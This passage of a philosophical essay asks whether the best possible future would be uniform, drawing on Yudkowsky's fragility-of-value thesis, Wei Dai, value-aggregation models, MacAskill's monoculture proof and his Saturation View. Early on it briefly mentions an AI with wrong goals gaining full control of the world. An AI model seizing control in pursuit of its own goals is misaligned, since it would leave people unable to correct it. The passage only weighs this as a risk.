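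The fragility thesis may also be too strong. If any slight difference in values were disastrous, two friends who differ slightly in how much they care about novelty should each expect the other's ideal future to be nearly worthless. Few people believe that about their friends. Yudkowsky says that only some omissions destroy everything, so he could reply that caring somewhat less about novelty is harmless and only its complete absence is disastrous. That reply would preserve the boredom example but make the thesis less alarming, because a complete absence of boredom is hard to overlook.

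The researcher Katja Grace has made a related objection. She doubts the claim that almost any gap between our description of the good and the good itself would make us lose everything. If an AI with slightly wrong values did not abruptly take over the world, people could go on modifying it and building others. The outcome would then depend on how strongly the error pushes the world away from good futures and how strongly people can push back. A civilisation that noticed its entertainments were becoming repetitive could ask for new ones, so on these assumptions the failure doesn't look hard to avoid. Yudkowsky worries that once an AI with the wrong goals has full control, nobody who wants the missing value back will be left. He and Grace disagree largely about how quickly such a system could gain control.

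Even if Grace is right about this, a uniform future is no better or worse for it. Fragility concerns how easily a civilisation could miss the best future, while the wiki sentence is about what the best future looks like. The boredom example is relevant to both only because the missing value is a dislike of repetition.

### Where people want novelty

Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* argues that an intelligent agent need not get bored. An agent has to try new things to discover better methods, but exploration becomes less useful over time. A paperclip maximiser would at first use a lot of its resources to look for better ways to make paperclips. As the improvements became smaller, it would search less and produce more, repeating the best known method. A hedonist who searches for the most efficient design and then repeats it does the same. People, by contrast, want a steady supply of new things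 for its own sake, even when searching for better methods is no longer worthwhile.

People want novelty only at certain levels. Yudkowsky writes that nobody should get bored with breathing, or with switching transistors if that is what their brain does. These processes are too simple to vary much, and more interesting activities depend on them. Habits such as learning from evidence or caring about conscious beings are at the other extreme, so general that they leave room for an immense range of activities. Someone who got bored with learning from evidence and decided to believe whatever they read on an internet forum would be making a mistake. Novelty belongs between these extremes, in the games people play and the problems they solve.

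He also does not count trivial changes as novelty. Playing one level of Super Mario Brothers for ever is still boring if the pixels are a slightly different colour each time. Roughly, an activity is new to a mind if it can still teach that mind something. By this standard, a hedonist who varied only the shade of blue in the background of each blissful experience would add no novelty.

So boredom, as Yudkowsky describes it, is a strong objection to a mind that replays a single moment, but not to uniform hardware. It is a much weaker objection to the trillion identical planets, because everyone on them could learn something new every day and never live through the same day twice. If novelty depends on what a mind has already learned, exact copies elsewhere don't reduce it. A traveller who toured the planets would be bored by the second one, but there need not be any travellers. Anyone who thinks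 the trillionth planet adds less than the first must value variety across separate lives, which is different from wanting to avoid boredom.

People also differ in how much novelty they need. One commenter asked whether this was the human concept of boredom or only Yudkowsky's, since plenty of people seem happy to keep winning in the same way year after year. Another pointed out that interest recovers with time, so strawberries every six months may not become steadily less enjoyable. If that is true of enough pleasures, even a single life could repeat a very long cycle of experiences without becoming tedious, and a civilisation could meet the demand for novelty with a large but finite stock of them.

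### The exchange about rice and humans

In the comments on Yudkowsky's *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, two LessWrong contributors argued about whether human values determine something that the universe should be filled with. The argument followed a discussion of whether a paperclip maximiser would be easier to build than an AI with good values. The proponent of the idea observed that many people on the site seemed to believe there is something humans really want and would still want however much they improved themselves. An AI that filled the universe with that thing would technically be doing what a paperclip maximiser does, though people who favoured it wouldn't describe it that way.

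The critic answered that humans want certain conditions, including variety, and that this "in no way implies a material tiling". The critic added that computronium was the only material even a large minority might plausibly accept. Without a specific argument to the contrary, the proponent expected that whatever conditions humans most value would define a class of objects that satisfies them best. He thought this was true even of variety, except the trivial kind, where anything is good as long as it is new. He thought the ideal would be computronium running simulated humans in the best possible simulated environment, unless people care about knowing truly that they don't live in a simulation.

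The critic replied that nobody on the site wanted to tile the universe with white rice, even though having plenty of food is closely tied to food itself. Similarly, a social circle needs other people, but few of us want to tile the universe with humans. He wrote that tiling implies a uniformity we won't want, "certainly not on a local scale, and probably not on a macroscale ...". He added that whether a universe of computronium was heaven or hell would depend on the programs it ran.

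The proponent is right that if a standard of value has a maximum, some arrangement satisfies it best. But that arrangement is of the whole universe, and it may have no repeating parts. Even if some combination of guests would make the best possible dinner party, it does not follow that the host should fill the room with copies of one guest. To show that the best universe repeats a single tile, the proponent must assume that value in one place adds to value elsewhere regardless of what is there. The hedonist's argument states this assumption explicitly as its second step.

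Rice and humans are poor tiles because each is only one ingredient of a good life, which has little to do with uniformity. Rice is valuable because people eat it, and a universe of rice would have nobody to eat it. A universe packed with humans would have no food, no homes and nowhere to go. A tile that contained people, rice, kitchens and friends would avoid this problem, and neither example gives us a reason to reject it. The critic was certain only about the local scale, where he has the stronger argument, and he was sensible to say "probably" about the larger scale.

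### Complicated values with a simple best outcome

Yudkowsky's mind without boredom is a counterexample to the wiki's inference. It has nearly all of our values, so its values are nearly as complex as ours, yet as he describes it, it most prefers one experience repeated everywhere. A hedonist, by contrast, could count pleasure only the first time a mind has a given experience. Her values can still be stated in one line, but replaying one perfect moment to the same mind would be worthless by her theory. The two cases differ because of what a single value is about, not because of how long the values take to describe.

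A defender of the wiki might say that Yudkowsky misdescribed his own example, because a mind that still cared about real friendship and real discovery would want more than one experience. That may be true, but it would give the mind a reason to enlarge the repeating unit, perhaps to a whole society living through the same century again and again. Without boredom, the mind would have no obvious reason to make one copy of the unit different from another.

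Wei Dai, who devised the case of the 100 simulations, argued in 2010 that complex values can lead to simple futures. He accepted that human values are complex and that people often underestimate this, but he disputed the assumption that anyone who faithfully inherits those values must create a future that reflects their complexity. He imagined an alien with all the values of a typical human and one more, a desire to fill the universe with orgasmium (the older name for hedonium). Fulfilling this desire has orders of magnitude more utility for him than achieving any of his other goals. As long as it is impossible, he is largely indistinguishable from an ordinary human. If he passes his values on to a superintelligent AI, however, the universe ends up rather simple, although his values are no less complex than ours.

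The case does not strictly refute the wiki sentence. The alien also loves his friends, and he might well prefer a universe of hedonium with one small planet for them to a universe of hedonium alone. The best arrangement would then be very slightly mixed. But if one planet is enough to make the sentence true, the sentence offers little reassurance to people who fear a uniform future. And if hedonium outweighs the alien's other values in every region, however small, the best arrangement would be entirely hedonium.

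### Simple values with a complicated result

In the discussion after Dai's argument, one commenter thought the main problem was the opposite mistake of assuming that a complicated outcome must have come from complicated values. A goal as simple as having as many offspring as possible can lead to immense diversity, and the goal of winning at the board game go has led to very elaborate programs. Even filling the universe with hedonium would require interstellar travel, nuclear fusion and defeating any rival civilisations on the way.

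Others replied that he was confusing what is hard to do with what takes a lot of information to describe. Given a finite set of possible outcomes, a program can score them all by a utility function U and print the best. If K stands for Kolmogorov complexity, then

K(best outcome) ≤ K(U) + K(set of possible outcomes) + a constant.

Such a program might run for longer than the age of the universe, but Kolmogorov complexity does not depend on running time. If U and the set of options are both simple to describe, at least one best outcome must therefore be simple in this technical sense, however varied it looks. The commenter pointed out that a simple problem can also have complicated solutions. The equation sin(x) = 0 has infinitely many roots, most of which have enormously long descriptions. His opponent agreed and narrowed his claim to say that no simple problem has only complicated solutions.

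The formula doesn't help the wiki's defenders either. It sets an upper bound on the complexity of the best outcome but no lower bound, so a very long U permits a complicated universe without requiring one. The spaceships and fusion reactors are only means. If a button could turn everything into hedonium directly, as one participant in the discussion imagined, the same values would produce none of that machinery. Besides, most people who hope for a complex future are hoping for complex minds and societies rather than complex machinery.

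A proof that our best future is complex would not settle whether it is uniform. Describing a library of a million different books takes roughly as much information as the books contain. Describing a trillion identical copies of that library takes only about 40 more bits, to state the number of copies. The trillion libraries are therefore both complex and uniform. Conversely, a library with exactly one copy of every possible 400-page book has no repeats, but a very short program could print the whole collection.

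### Values that grow with resources

Since complexity doesn't settle whether a uniform arrangement could be best, the answer must depend on what the values are about or how they fit together. Dai suggested looking at how each value responds to more resources. People have many values that don't reduce to one another, but he thought most of them don't seem to scale very well. With a whole galaxy, we might easily satisfy nearly all of them, and the few that remained would determine what we did with the rest of the universe.

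Suppose that one solar system is enough for all the friendship, art and justice that anybody wants, while pleasure goes on adding value without limit. A civilisation with 100 billion stars would use one for friendship, art and justice and turn the rest into hedonium. Its values could be as complex as Frankena's list, yet almost all of its territory would be uniform. If exploration or storytelling were the value that scaled, the same civilisation might fill its territory with things that never repeat. Dai said that the future need not be mostly simple in his scenario, and he did not claim to know which human values scale.

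He saw a practical use for the answer. If only a few values scale, people could get almost everything they want from a superintelligence with just those values, and might avoid the risky work of extracting all of human morality from human brains. They would have to weigh the loss from leaving values out against the possible loss from errors in the extraction. He hesitated to publish the idea because he thought underestimating the complexity of our values was arguably the greater danger.

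The proposal also assumes that the total value is the sum of the separate values. If the values multiply instead, one that needs few resources can still matter everywhere. For instance, if pleasure is worth nothing to a being without friends, filling one solar system with friendship would leave pleasure worthless to friendless beings in the other 99,999,999,999. The civilisation would have to supply friends wherever it supplied pleasure.

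## How the way values combine decides the question

A list of values can't rank outcomes without a rule for combining them. Two people who care only about beauty and bliss may still want very different universes if one adds the two together and the other thinks an extra amount of either matters less the more of it there already is. Whether a uniform arrangement can be best depends much more on rules like these than on how many values a person has.

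In an invented example, a civilisation has 100 units of matter and can arrange each unit in one of three designs, A, B or C. A unit of A yields 10 units of beauty and no bliss, and a unit of B yields 10 units of bliss and no beauty. C is a hybrid arrangement, a single pattern that serves two or more values at once. A poor version of C yields 4 units each of beauty and bliss, and a good version yields 6 of each. The example assumes that the civilisation can measure beauty against bliss, although some philosophers deny that all values share a common scale.

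### Adding values together

Suppose the civilisation counts a unit of beauty as 1 and a unit of bliss as 1.1. A then scores 10 per unit of matter, B scores 11, the poor hybrid 8.4 and the good hybrid 12.6. As in the hedonist's case, all the matter should go to the design with the highest score. If the engineers can build only the poor hybrid, the best world is all B and scores 1,100. If they can build the good one, the best world is all C and scores 1,260. Both worlds are uniform, although the civilisation regards beauty and bliss as irreducibly different goods.

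The all-B world contains no beauty, even though the civilisation values beauty almost as much as bliss. If a unit of A yielded 12 units of beauty instead of 10, the same civilisation would give up all its bliss and build only A, so a critic would be wrong to say that it doesn't really value beauty. The constant exchange rate seems wrong, because it makes the last beautiful thing in the universe worth no more than one of a billion.

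People with quite different priorities could agree on the same uniform world. If beauty has a weight of 1, the good hybrid wins for any weight on bliss between two-thirds and one and a half. The poor hybrid never wins. Whatever the weights, it scores less than the average of A and B, so at least one of those two must beat it.

### Diminishing returns and hybrids

Diminishing returns mean that each further amount of a good adds less value than the last. A simple way to represent them is to score a world by

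V = √(total beauty) + √(total bliss).

Going from 0 to 100 units of beauty then adds 10 to the score, while going from 900 to 1,000 adds only 1.6. The table compares this rule with the weighted sum.

| World | Total beauty | Total bliss | Weighted sum | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All A | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 31.6 |
| All B | 0 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 31.6 |
| Half A, half B | 500 | 500 | 1,050 | 44.7 |
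| All C, poor version | 400 | 400 | 840 | 40.0 |
| All C, good version | 600 | 600 | 1,260 | 49.0 |

If the engineers have only the poor hybrid, the best world is now half A and half B, which scores far higher than a world of nothing but bliss. If they have the good hybrid, a world made entirely of it scores higher than any mixture. A hybrid breaks even if it yields 5 units of beauty and 5 of bliss per unit of matter, because the half-and-half world already averages that much.

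The same problem arises in consumer choice. *A New Approach to Consumer Theory* (Lancaster, 1976) assumes that people have preferences over the characteristics of goods rather than the goods themselves, and that each good supplies several characteristics in fixed proportions. A diagram of the theory in *Empirical test of the Lancaster characteristics model* (Wierenga, 1984) shows four hypothetical products, one of which no sensible shopper would buy, because splitting the same budget between two of the others would provide more of both characteristics. The poor hybrid is like that product, except that the budget is matter instead of money. Any rule that always ranks more total beauty and more total bliss higher will rank the mixture above the hybrid, whether or not returns diminish.

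Building only a productive hybrid can be slightly worse than building a mixture, depending on the civilisation's values. Suppose the civilisation doubles the square root of bliss before adding it. A world made only of the good hybrid, C, then scores 73.5, but a world with about 68 units of C and 32 of B scores 74.2. C supplies beauty and bliss in equal amounts, and this civilisation wants a larger share of bliss. Building only C would lose it less than 1 per cent of the value.

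Pluralism alone, then, doesn't require a mixture, but diminishing returns do if they set in early enough and no hybrid serves the same values better than the mixture can. If bliss only starts to add less value after the first million units of matter, a civilisation with 100 units will never reach that point and can simply add its values up.

It also matters which values have diminishing returns. Wei Dai's suggestion that only a few human values scale with resources corresponds to a rule such as

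V = √(total beauty) + total bliss.

With A and B available, the best use of the 100 units gives one-fortieth of a unit to A, for beauty, and the rest to B, for bliss. A would still get only one-fortieth of a unit if the civilisation had a billion units.

Diminishing returns can lead even a monist to build a varied universe. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays on how good the future could be, MacAskill (2025) considers a classical utilitarian, who values only pleasure and tries to maximise the chance of producing an infinite amount of value. She would try the most promising methods first and then less likely ones, so each further galaxy would add less to her chance of success. Her universe might therefore be full of different experiments.

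Increasing returns have the opposite effect. If the civilisation squared each total before adding them, all A would score 1,000,000, the good hybrid 720,000, and half A and half B 500,000. It should then pursue either beauty or bliss and abandon the other. Few people think a good becomes more valuable as it becomes more common, so this rule has little appeal as an account of what matters. The rule may still describe production, because large societies gain from specialisation and trade.

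### Why a mixture can also be uniform

A civilisation that wants half A and half B still has to decide where to put them. It could fill one hemisphere with A and the other with B, or alternate them like the squares of a chessboard. The totals are the same, so both layouts score 44.7. But the chessboard is a uniform arrangement, because it repeats the same pattern of one unit of A beside one unit of B.

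This weakens the claim in the Alignment Forum entry that no homogeneous organisation of matter is optimal for complex values. Diminishing returns may rule out a universe made of a single ingredient, but if value depends only on totals, the civilisation can combine ingredients in the right proportions in a larger unit and copy that unit.

The unit need not contain many ingredients either. In the early twentieth century the mathematician Constantin Carathéodory proved a theorem about convex shapes that implies a limit. If there are n values, if every design yields the same amount per unit of matter at any scale, and if more of each value is always better, then some best world uses no more than n designs. The application to value is an exercise in geometry and not an established result in ethics, but it is hard to avoid once one grants the assumptions. Someone who valued thirty different kinds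 of thing, with diminishing returns in all of them, could get the best possible world by repeating a block of at most thirty designs. (If the ideal proportions were awkward fractions, the block would match them only approximately, and a larger block would match them more closely.)

A person who objects to the chessboard must care about more than the totals. She might care which goods occur together, and value beauty more where someone can enjoy it. Or she might value variety in itself, and so care how many different beautiful things there are.

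### Where the values multiply

In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in the *Better Futures* series, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A low score on one factor then lowers the value of the whole, however well the future does on the rest. They think a future of happy, free clones could fall far short of the ideal, as could one of happy, diverse, engineered drones.

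Their toy model draws each factor at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5, but the average future is worth only about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile about 0.48. Nearly all futures are therefore poor compared with the best, including many that do fairly well on most factors. The model assumes the factors are independent, which is doubtful because free people may also tend to be happier and more diverse. If high values on different factors tend to occur together, great futures are more common than in the model.

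Whether multiplying values favours uniformity depends on whether one multiplies before or after summing across the universe. If a civilisation multiplies total beauty by total bliss in the beauty and bliss example, half A and half B scores 500 × 500 = 250,000, the poor hybrid scores 160,000, and the good hybrid scores 360,000. The ranking is the same as with square roots.

A scoring rule could instead multiply beauty by bliss within each unit of matter and then add the results. Every unit of A scores 10 × 0 = 0, and every unit of B also scores 0. Each unit of the poor hybrid scores 4 × 4 = 16, for a total of 1,600, so the hybrid now beats every mixture of A and B.

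Each rule fits some real values. If beauty is good even when nobody sees it, a beautiful empty planet and an ugly one full of blissful people might together make a good universe. If only people's enjoyment of beauty matters, the two planets are worthless, because the beauty is on one and the people are on the other. Friendship and pleasure also combine in this second way if pleasure is worth nothing to a being without friends.

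Values that depend on one another in this way make a block of pure hedonium look terrible, but they strengthen the case for a uniform arrangement whose repeating unit has a rich mix of ingredients. The civilisation should find the best combination and supply it everywhere. It should also search carefully, because MacAskill notes that when an arrangement's value is a product of its performance on many dimensions, the distribution of value has a fat tail, so a few arrangements are enormously better than the rest. If designs for the repeating unit varied like the futures in the toy model, a civilisation that chose a design at the 75th percentile would get about 7 per cent of the value of one at the 99.9th.

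Multiplying the values together rules out a uniform universe only if one of those values is the diversity of the whole universe. A uniform universe then scores badly because it lacks diversity, and it would also score badly under many other ways of combining the values.

### Whether value has a limit

The square-root rule has diminishing returns but no ceiling, so a civilisation with enough matter could reach any score. Other rules are bounded, meaning that no universe, however large, can be worth more than some fixed amount. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare bounded and unbounded views to find out how hard it would be to achieve a near-best future, but much of what they say also bears on whether that future would be uniform.

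Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most plausible unbounded views are linear, so that twice the resources make twice the value possible. These views are separable at large enough scales, meaning that each region adds to the total independently of the others. They conclude that there must be a single "value-efficient" arrangement, which a civilisation should recreate as many times as it can. It might be a planet that lasts for epochs, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Several arrangements could in principle tie for best, but they think this is unlikely.

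Linear views, which add the value of one region to the value of the next, are very demanding. Our civilisation could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. A society that filled all the galaxies with its second-best design might also lose most of the value, if the best design is much better. This is true whether or not the view is hedonistic.

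If value has an upper limit, returns must diminish as a universe approaches it. But the limit may apply to the value of the whole universe, including parts we will never see. On leading cosmological theories, the observable universe is a tiny part of the total, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think it very likely that a vast number of alien civilisations exist elsewhere. If so, humanity can make only a tiny difference to the total value. Over a small enough range, a smooth curve is almost a straight line, so a view with such a limit implies nearly the same choices as a linear one.

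In the worked example, suppose that aliens have already produced 4 trillion units of beauty and 1 trillion units of bliss, and that the civilisation applies the square-root rule to the whole universe. One more unit of bliss then adds twice as much to the score as one more unit of beauty. If a unit of beauty counts as 1 and a unit of bliss as 2, each unit of matter is worth 20 as B, 18 as the good hybrid and 10 as A. The civilisation should therefore turn all 100 units of matter into B, whereas under the same rule it should build only C if it were alone.

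A civilisation that maximises expected value can choose a design even if it does not know what aliens have made. It can average the value of an extra unit of beauty over all the possibilities, do the same for bliss, and fill its territory with the design that scores highest. Uncertainty might change which design it chooses, but would not normally give it a reason to mix designs. A universe shared by many civilisations could therefore be varied as a whole even if each civilisation made its own region uniform.

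Diminishing returns have more effect if the civilisation cares only about the difference it makes itself, and if it can approach the limit with the resources it can reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such views face major problems. One is that these views violate stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of goodness, and a higher chance of reaching some. It also seems odd for a symphony to be worth less if humans wrote the previous thousand, but not if aliens did.

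A bounded view also needs a rule for combining good things with bad ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a world that has 10 units of good and 1 of bad with a world that has 5 of good and none of bad. Someone who aggregates jointly subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit, which leaves the first world with a balance of 9, so they prefer it. Someone who aggregates separately applies the limit to the goods and to the bads before comparing the results, and may prefer the second world.

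If goods and bads are aggregated separately, the best planet to build once may not be the best planet to repeat. Suppose that x units of good are worth x/(1,000 + x), and that x units of bad subtract the same amount. A single planet with 10 units of good and 1 of bad scores 0.0089, which beats the 0.0050 of a planet with 5 of good and none of bad. With a thousand copies of each, the first kind scores 0.41 and the second 0.83, because the value of the goods is now close to its limit while the bads are still subtracting more. Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that on a natural version of this view, a civilisation spread across every star it can reach would fall short of a mostly great future if even one part in 10²² of its resources went to bad ends. Since a uniform universe would repeat any flaw in its basic unit, its designers would have to remove almost all suffering from that unit.

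### The proof that a monoculture beats variety

A pluralist might hope to avoid all this by thinking about whole lives instead of units of beauty and bliss. A good life contains many different goods, and perhaps no formula can combine them neatly. But MacAskill gives a short proof that this doesn't help. It shows that a monoculture, a world made up of copies of one life or experience, or of very few, can beat a world of varied and excellent lives. He wants to resist the conclusion, but the proof relies on only two principles, and almost all prominent theories of population ethics accept both:

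- **Pareto:** if the same beings exist in two worlds, none is worse off in the first and at least one is better off, the first world is better.
- **Anonymity:** two worlds with the same number of beings at each level of wellbeing are equally good.

Suppose three people lead very different lives. Ann is a marine biologist with a wellbeing of 8, Ben is a cellist with 9, and Cleo is a novelist with 10. In a second world, their lives are just as different, but all three are at 10. By Pareto, this world is better than the original. A third world contains three exact copies of Cleo. By Anonymity, it is exactly as good as the second, since both contain three people at 10. The world of three Cleos is therefore better than the original world.

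The same steps work for a trillion people. As MacAskill points out, the uniform world also has a higher total (30 against 27 in this example), a higher average and a more equal distribution. Any theory on which one of these matters gives a separate reason to prefer the uniform world.

The proof makes no assumption about what wellbeing consists of. Ann's 8 might come from knowledge and adventure, Ben's 9 from beauty and skill, and Cleo's 10 from friendship, imagination and a good reputation. The formula that turns these goods into a level of wellbeing may be very complicated, with diminishing returns, products and thirty separate terms, but Pareto and Anonymity apply only to the resulting levels. MacAskill calls the view that these levels contain all the information we need to rank worlds "formal welfarism". A formal welfarist who is a pluralist about wellbeing will want Cleo's life to contain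 a wider range of goods than a hedonist would, but has no more reason than the hedonist to want lives like Ann's and Ben's as well.

Ann and Ben could reach 10 in the middle world through any kind of life, because Pareto concerns the same beings and does not require them to lead the same kinds of life. The argument therefore holds even if no marine biologist can reach 10. If Ann and Ben could reach 10 by living exactly as Cleo does, Pareto alone would show that a world with three lives of Cleo's kind was better than the original, and Anonymity would be needed only to replace Ann and Ben with other people. A person who rejects the conclusion has to give up one of the principles in its unrestricted form, as MacAskill does because he values variety for its own sake.

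The proof compares worlds with given levels of wellbeing and doesn't cover how to produce them. With a fixed stock of matter, a follower of the total view might produce more wellbeing by copying a life that requires less matter than Cleo's, but the result would still be a monoculture.

### How large the repeating unit must be

A more important gap between the proof and a plan for the universe is that the proof only stipulates that each of the three Cleos is at 10. The original Cleo may owe her wellbeing partly to Ann, her closest friend, and to Ben, whose playing inspires her novels. Three Cleos in a room without them, each with the same memories and the same half-finished manuscript, might be considerably worse off.

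A reader who commented on MacAskill's reply to his critics made a more general argument. On some theories of wellbeing, relationships are good in themselves and require people who differ from one another, so a friendship with one's own clone would be worth less. A civilisation that accepted such a theory would have to build communities rather than fill the universe with copies of its happiest person. It could still repeat units that were large enough, though, and the reader did not think that many copies of an upgraded Earth would be obviously worse than a more varied universe.

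The reader also pointed out that this is compatible with separability. Even if Cleo's wellbeing depends on her surroundings, a given level of wellbeing need not count for more or less depending on what exists elsewhere. A follower of the total view can therefore accept the whole argument and repeat the best community instead of the best life.

How large the repeating unit must be depends on how far the interactions reach. The following estimate is geometric, not a published result about value. Suppose that the value at each place depends only on what lies within some distance r of it, and that the universe's value is the sum of the values at all places. We can then cut a cube of width L from the best possible arrangement, which may never repeat, and fill space with copies of the cube.

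Any place more than r from the faces of the cube has exactly the same surroundings as it had in the best arrangement, so it keeps its full value. Only places near the seams can lose anything. They take up a share of the cube equal to

1 − (1 − 2r/L)³,

which is roughly 6r/L when L is much larger than r. The civilisation can choose a cube whose interior is at least as valuable, for its volume, as the best arrangement is on average. Provided that nothing near the seams is worse than nothing, repeating that cube loses at most a share of about 6r/L of the value.

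If friendship, trade and conversation reach one light year, for instance, a cube 600 light years wide would lose no more than about 1 per cent, and a cube ten times wider no more than about 0.1 per cent. Such a cube could contain thousands of different worlds, and a traveller who stayed within it would never find a repetition. The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light years across, so it would still have room for many copies.

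The estimate assumes that every region of space is equally suitable. This is far from true near a star but more reasonable over very large distances, where matter is spread fairly evenly. The estimate is also useless if r is close to the size of the reachable universe, because there is no room to repeat a cube much wider than r. If communities are already more than r apart, seams are not a problem. If those communities also have the same resources, the civilisation can make each one a copy of the best without losing anything.

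A limit on r is plausible for cause and effect, because the expansion of the universe will eventually carry most clusters of galaxies so far apart that they can no longer affect one another. But a person may think a second copy of a civilisation is worth less than the first even if no signal ever passes between them. For that person, value depends on what exists at any distance, so no cube is large enough for the argument to work.

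### Patterns that cannot repeat exactly

The geometric estimate shows only that some repeating arrangement comes close to the best. The mathematics of tiling shows that sometimes no repeating arrangement is exactly the best, even when interactions have a limited range.

In 1966 the mathematician Robert Berger studied square tiles with coloured edges, where touching edges must match in colour. He found a set of more than 20,000 kinds of tile that can cover an infinite plane, but only in patterns that never repeat exactly. In 2023 the amateur mathematician David Smith and three colleagues announced that a single 13-sided shape, which they called the "hat", also covers the plane only in non-repeating patterns. Some copies of the hat must be turned over. Mathematicians call tiles like these aperiodic.

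Suppose a civilisation has only Berger's tiles and awards one point for every pair of neighbouring edges that match. This rule is very simple, and it is entirely local because each point depends on two adjacent tiles. Yet no repeating arrangement can earn a perfect score, because every repeating pattern contains mismatches. Even very simple, local values can therefore rule out an exactly uniform optimum.

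The civilisation can still get as close to perfect as it likes by repeating a large enough block of a perfect pattern. If the block is 1,000 by 1,000 tiles, each copy accounts for 2 million pairs of neighbouring edges, and only the 2,000 along the seams might fail to match, so the loss is at most 0.1 per cent. Berger also proved that no general procedure can determine, for every possible set of tiles, whether the set can cover the plane. A civilisation with purely local values might therefore have no sure way of finding out whether a perfect arrangement exists, which is another reason to accept an approximation.

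Avoiding exact repetition also doesn't provide the kind of variety that most people want. A floor covered with hat tiles contains only one shape, and any small patch of the pattern recurs throughout the floor. Someone who dreaded a universe of identical blissful circuits would find little comfort in an aperiodic arrangement of them.

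## Variety as a value in its own right

Some people think a universe is better if it contains many different good things, even if the variety improves nobody's life. Theologians held a similar view for centuries, and in April 2026 MacAskill published a draft theory that puts it in mathematical form.

### Angels, stones and a thousand Virgils

In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas argued in *The Diversity among Things in General*, part of the *Summa Theologiae*, that God created the world to share and represent his goodness. In his view, no single creature can represent it adequately, so God made many kinds, and each supplies what others lack. Aquinas also thought that the best whole need not have the best parts. Giving every part of an animal the dignity of an eye, for example, would destroy what is good about the animal.

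Aquinas applied the same idea to angels. First Things' *Thomas Affirms Difference* quotes a passage from another of his works in which he grants that an angel is better than a stone but denies that two angels are therefore better than an angel and a stone. He argues that a universe with angels and other things is better than one with angels alone, because its perfection depends on how many natures it contains, not on how many individuals share the same nature.

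Aquinas also considered the suggestion that God should have made many worlds, since more good things are better than fewer. He replied that nobody aims at sheer number, because the same reasoning would favour three worlds over two, and so on without end. A hedonist who holds the total view can accept this conclusion, because she does think that another world is always better, and only the supply of matter limits how many she would make.

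In 1710 the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz compared sameness to a man filling his library with a thousand well-bound copies of Virgil. However good Virgil is, the library is poor. The comparison works because one man owns all the copies and gains nothing from the second. A thousand copies in a thousand homes would not be wasted. In a universe of identical lives, each life is experienced by someone different, so a hedonist will say that it resembles the thousand homes.

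### Four arguments for variety

MacAskill asks readers to compare two worlds of the same size. In Variety, a vast number of people lead very good lives that differ enormously in their bodies, personalities, interests and achievements. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. Pareto and Anonymity together imply that Homogeneity is better. MacAskill thinks Homogeneity is worse and gives four arguments for valuing variety in itself.

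MacAskill first imagines a moment of love or creative insight far more wonderful than anything anyone has yet felt. A civilisation could produce it, but another moment is very slightly better and takes the same resources. The civilisation therefore produces the better moment almost endlessly, and the first never occurs. This feels to him like a tremendous loss.

A reader can share that feeling without wanting a varied universe. The civilisation could produce the missing moment once, using almost none of its resources, and go on repeating the better one everywhere else. The example suggests that the first instance of a good thing has special value. To argue for variety throughout the universe, one would also have to show that the billionth copy is worth noticeably less than something new.

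The second argument comes closer to showing this. If people could live for an extraordinarily long time and choose what their lives contained, MacAskill thinks most would choose a wide range of wonderful experiences over endless repetition of the single best one, even if they were guaranteed never to be bored. He then appeals to an old test of impartiality, used by both C. I. Lewis and R. M. Hare, in which you judge an outcome by imagining that you live through every life in it. By that test, a universe of identical moments is like one immensely long life that repeats a single moment. In his replies to readers, MacAskill recommends this comparison to people who don't already find Homogeneity worse.

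The comparison is less decisive if each experience begins with no memory of the last, as it would for separate people. A second bowl of ice cream seems worth as much as the first to someone who has forgotten the first. Creative work is different, because a composer who lost her memory and wrote the same song again would seem to have wasted her effort. People also want some things in their lives to stay the same. Few would trade forty years with one spouse for a year with each of forty, but that doesn't mean the universe would be better if everybody had the same marriage. We apparently judge a life partly as a story, and it isn't obvious that we should judge a universe that way.

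MacAskill's third argument is that being first can add value. Michelangelo's *David* seems more valuable than any replica, and each further replica seems to add less. The first journey to the South Pole was a greater achievement than the thousandth. If art and achievements gain value from being first, lives and experiences may too. Someone who thinks that only wellbeing matters could instead say that the *David* is more valuable because it made a new kind of experience possible.

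The fourth argument is that valuing variety helps solve several old problems in population ethics. The strength of this argument depends on the details of the theory, particularly the upper limit it places on value.

MacAskill also considers two ways to explain the preference for Variety without treating variety as good in itself. Variety might be useful because different people discover different things and learn from one another. Or we might want it as a hedge, because we don't know what is valuable and a diverse future is more likely to contain something that is. He accepts both as good reasons to want variety, but Homogeneity still seems worse to him after he allows for them.

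The hedging explanation is hard to set aside in this way. In the thought experiments, we are told to assume that the repeated moment is very slightly better than the omitted one, but nobody has ever been in a position to know this. A reader who half-consciously doubts the ranking will feel that repetition is a mistake, despite being told to assume otherwise. A commenter on the draft published by the research organisation Forethought suggested another explanation. We may picture the copies as bored with one another or deceived about having friends, in which case they are not as well off as the example requires.

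### How the Saturation View works

The theory, called the Saturation View, grew out of MacAskill's work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. Its basic units are things that can have a level of wellbeing. They could be whole lives, but MacAskill prefers experiences. The theory turns a collection of these units into a number in four steps.

First, every experience has a type, which covers everything about its character except how good it is. Its type might include whether it feels like awe or cosiness, how complex it is, which senses it involves and what it is about. Second, all the possible types form a kind of landscape, in which similar types lie close together. MacAskill compares this landscape to a colour wheel in a dark room, with an array of tiny lamps above it.

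Third, each good experience sends current to the lamp above its own type and, more weakly, to the lamps nearby. The better the experience, the more current it sends. At any point s in the landscape, the total current, or intensity, is

I(s) = u₁k₁(s) + u₂k₂(s) + …,

where u₁ is the wellbeing of the first experience and k₁(s) is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks with distance and is 0 beyond a certain reach. Fourth, a function φ turns intensity into brightness. It rises more and more slowly, approaching a ceiling of 1 that it never reaches. The positive value of a world is its brightness added up over the whole landscape, with more weight on regions where more value is available. Bad experiences have their own intensity and brightness, and in the default version the theory subtracts the result.

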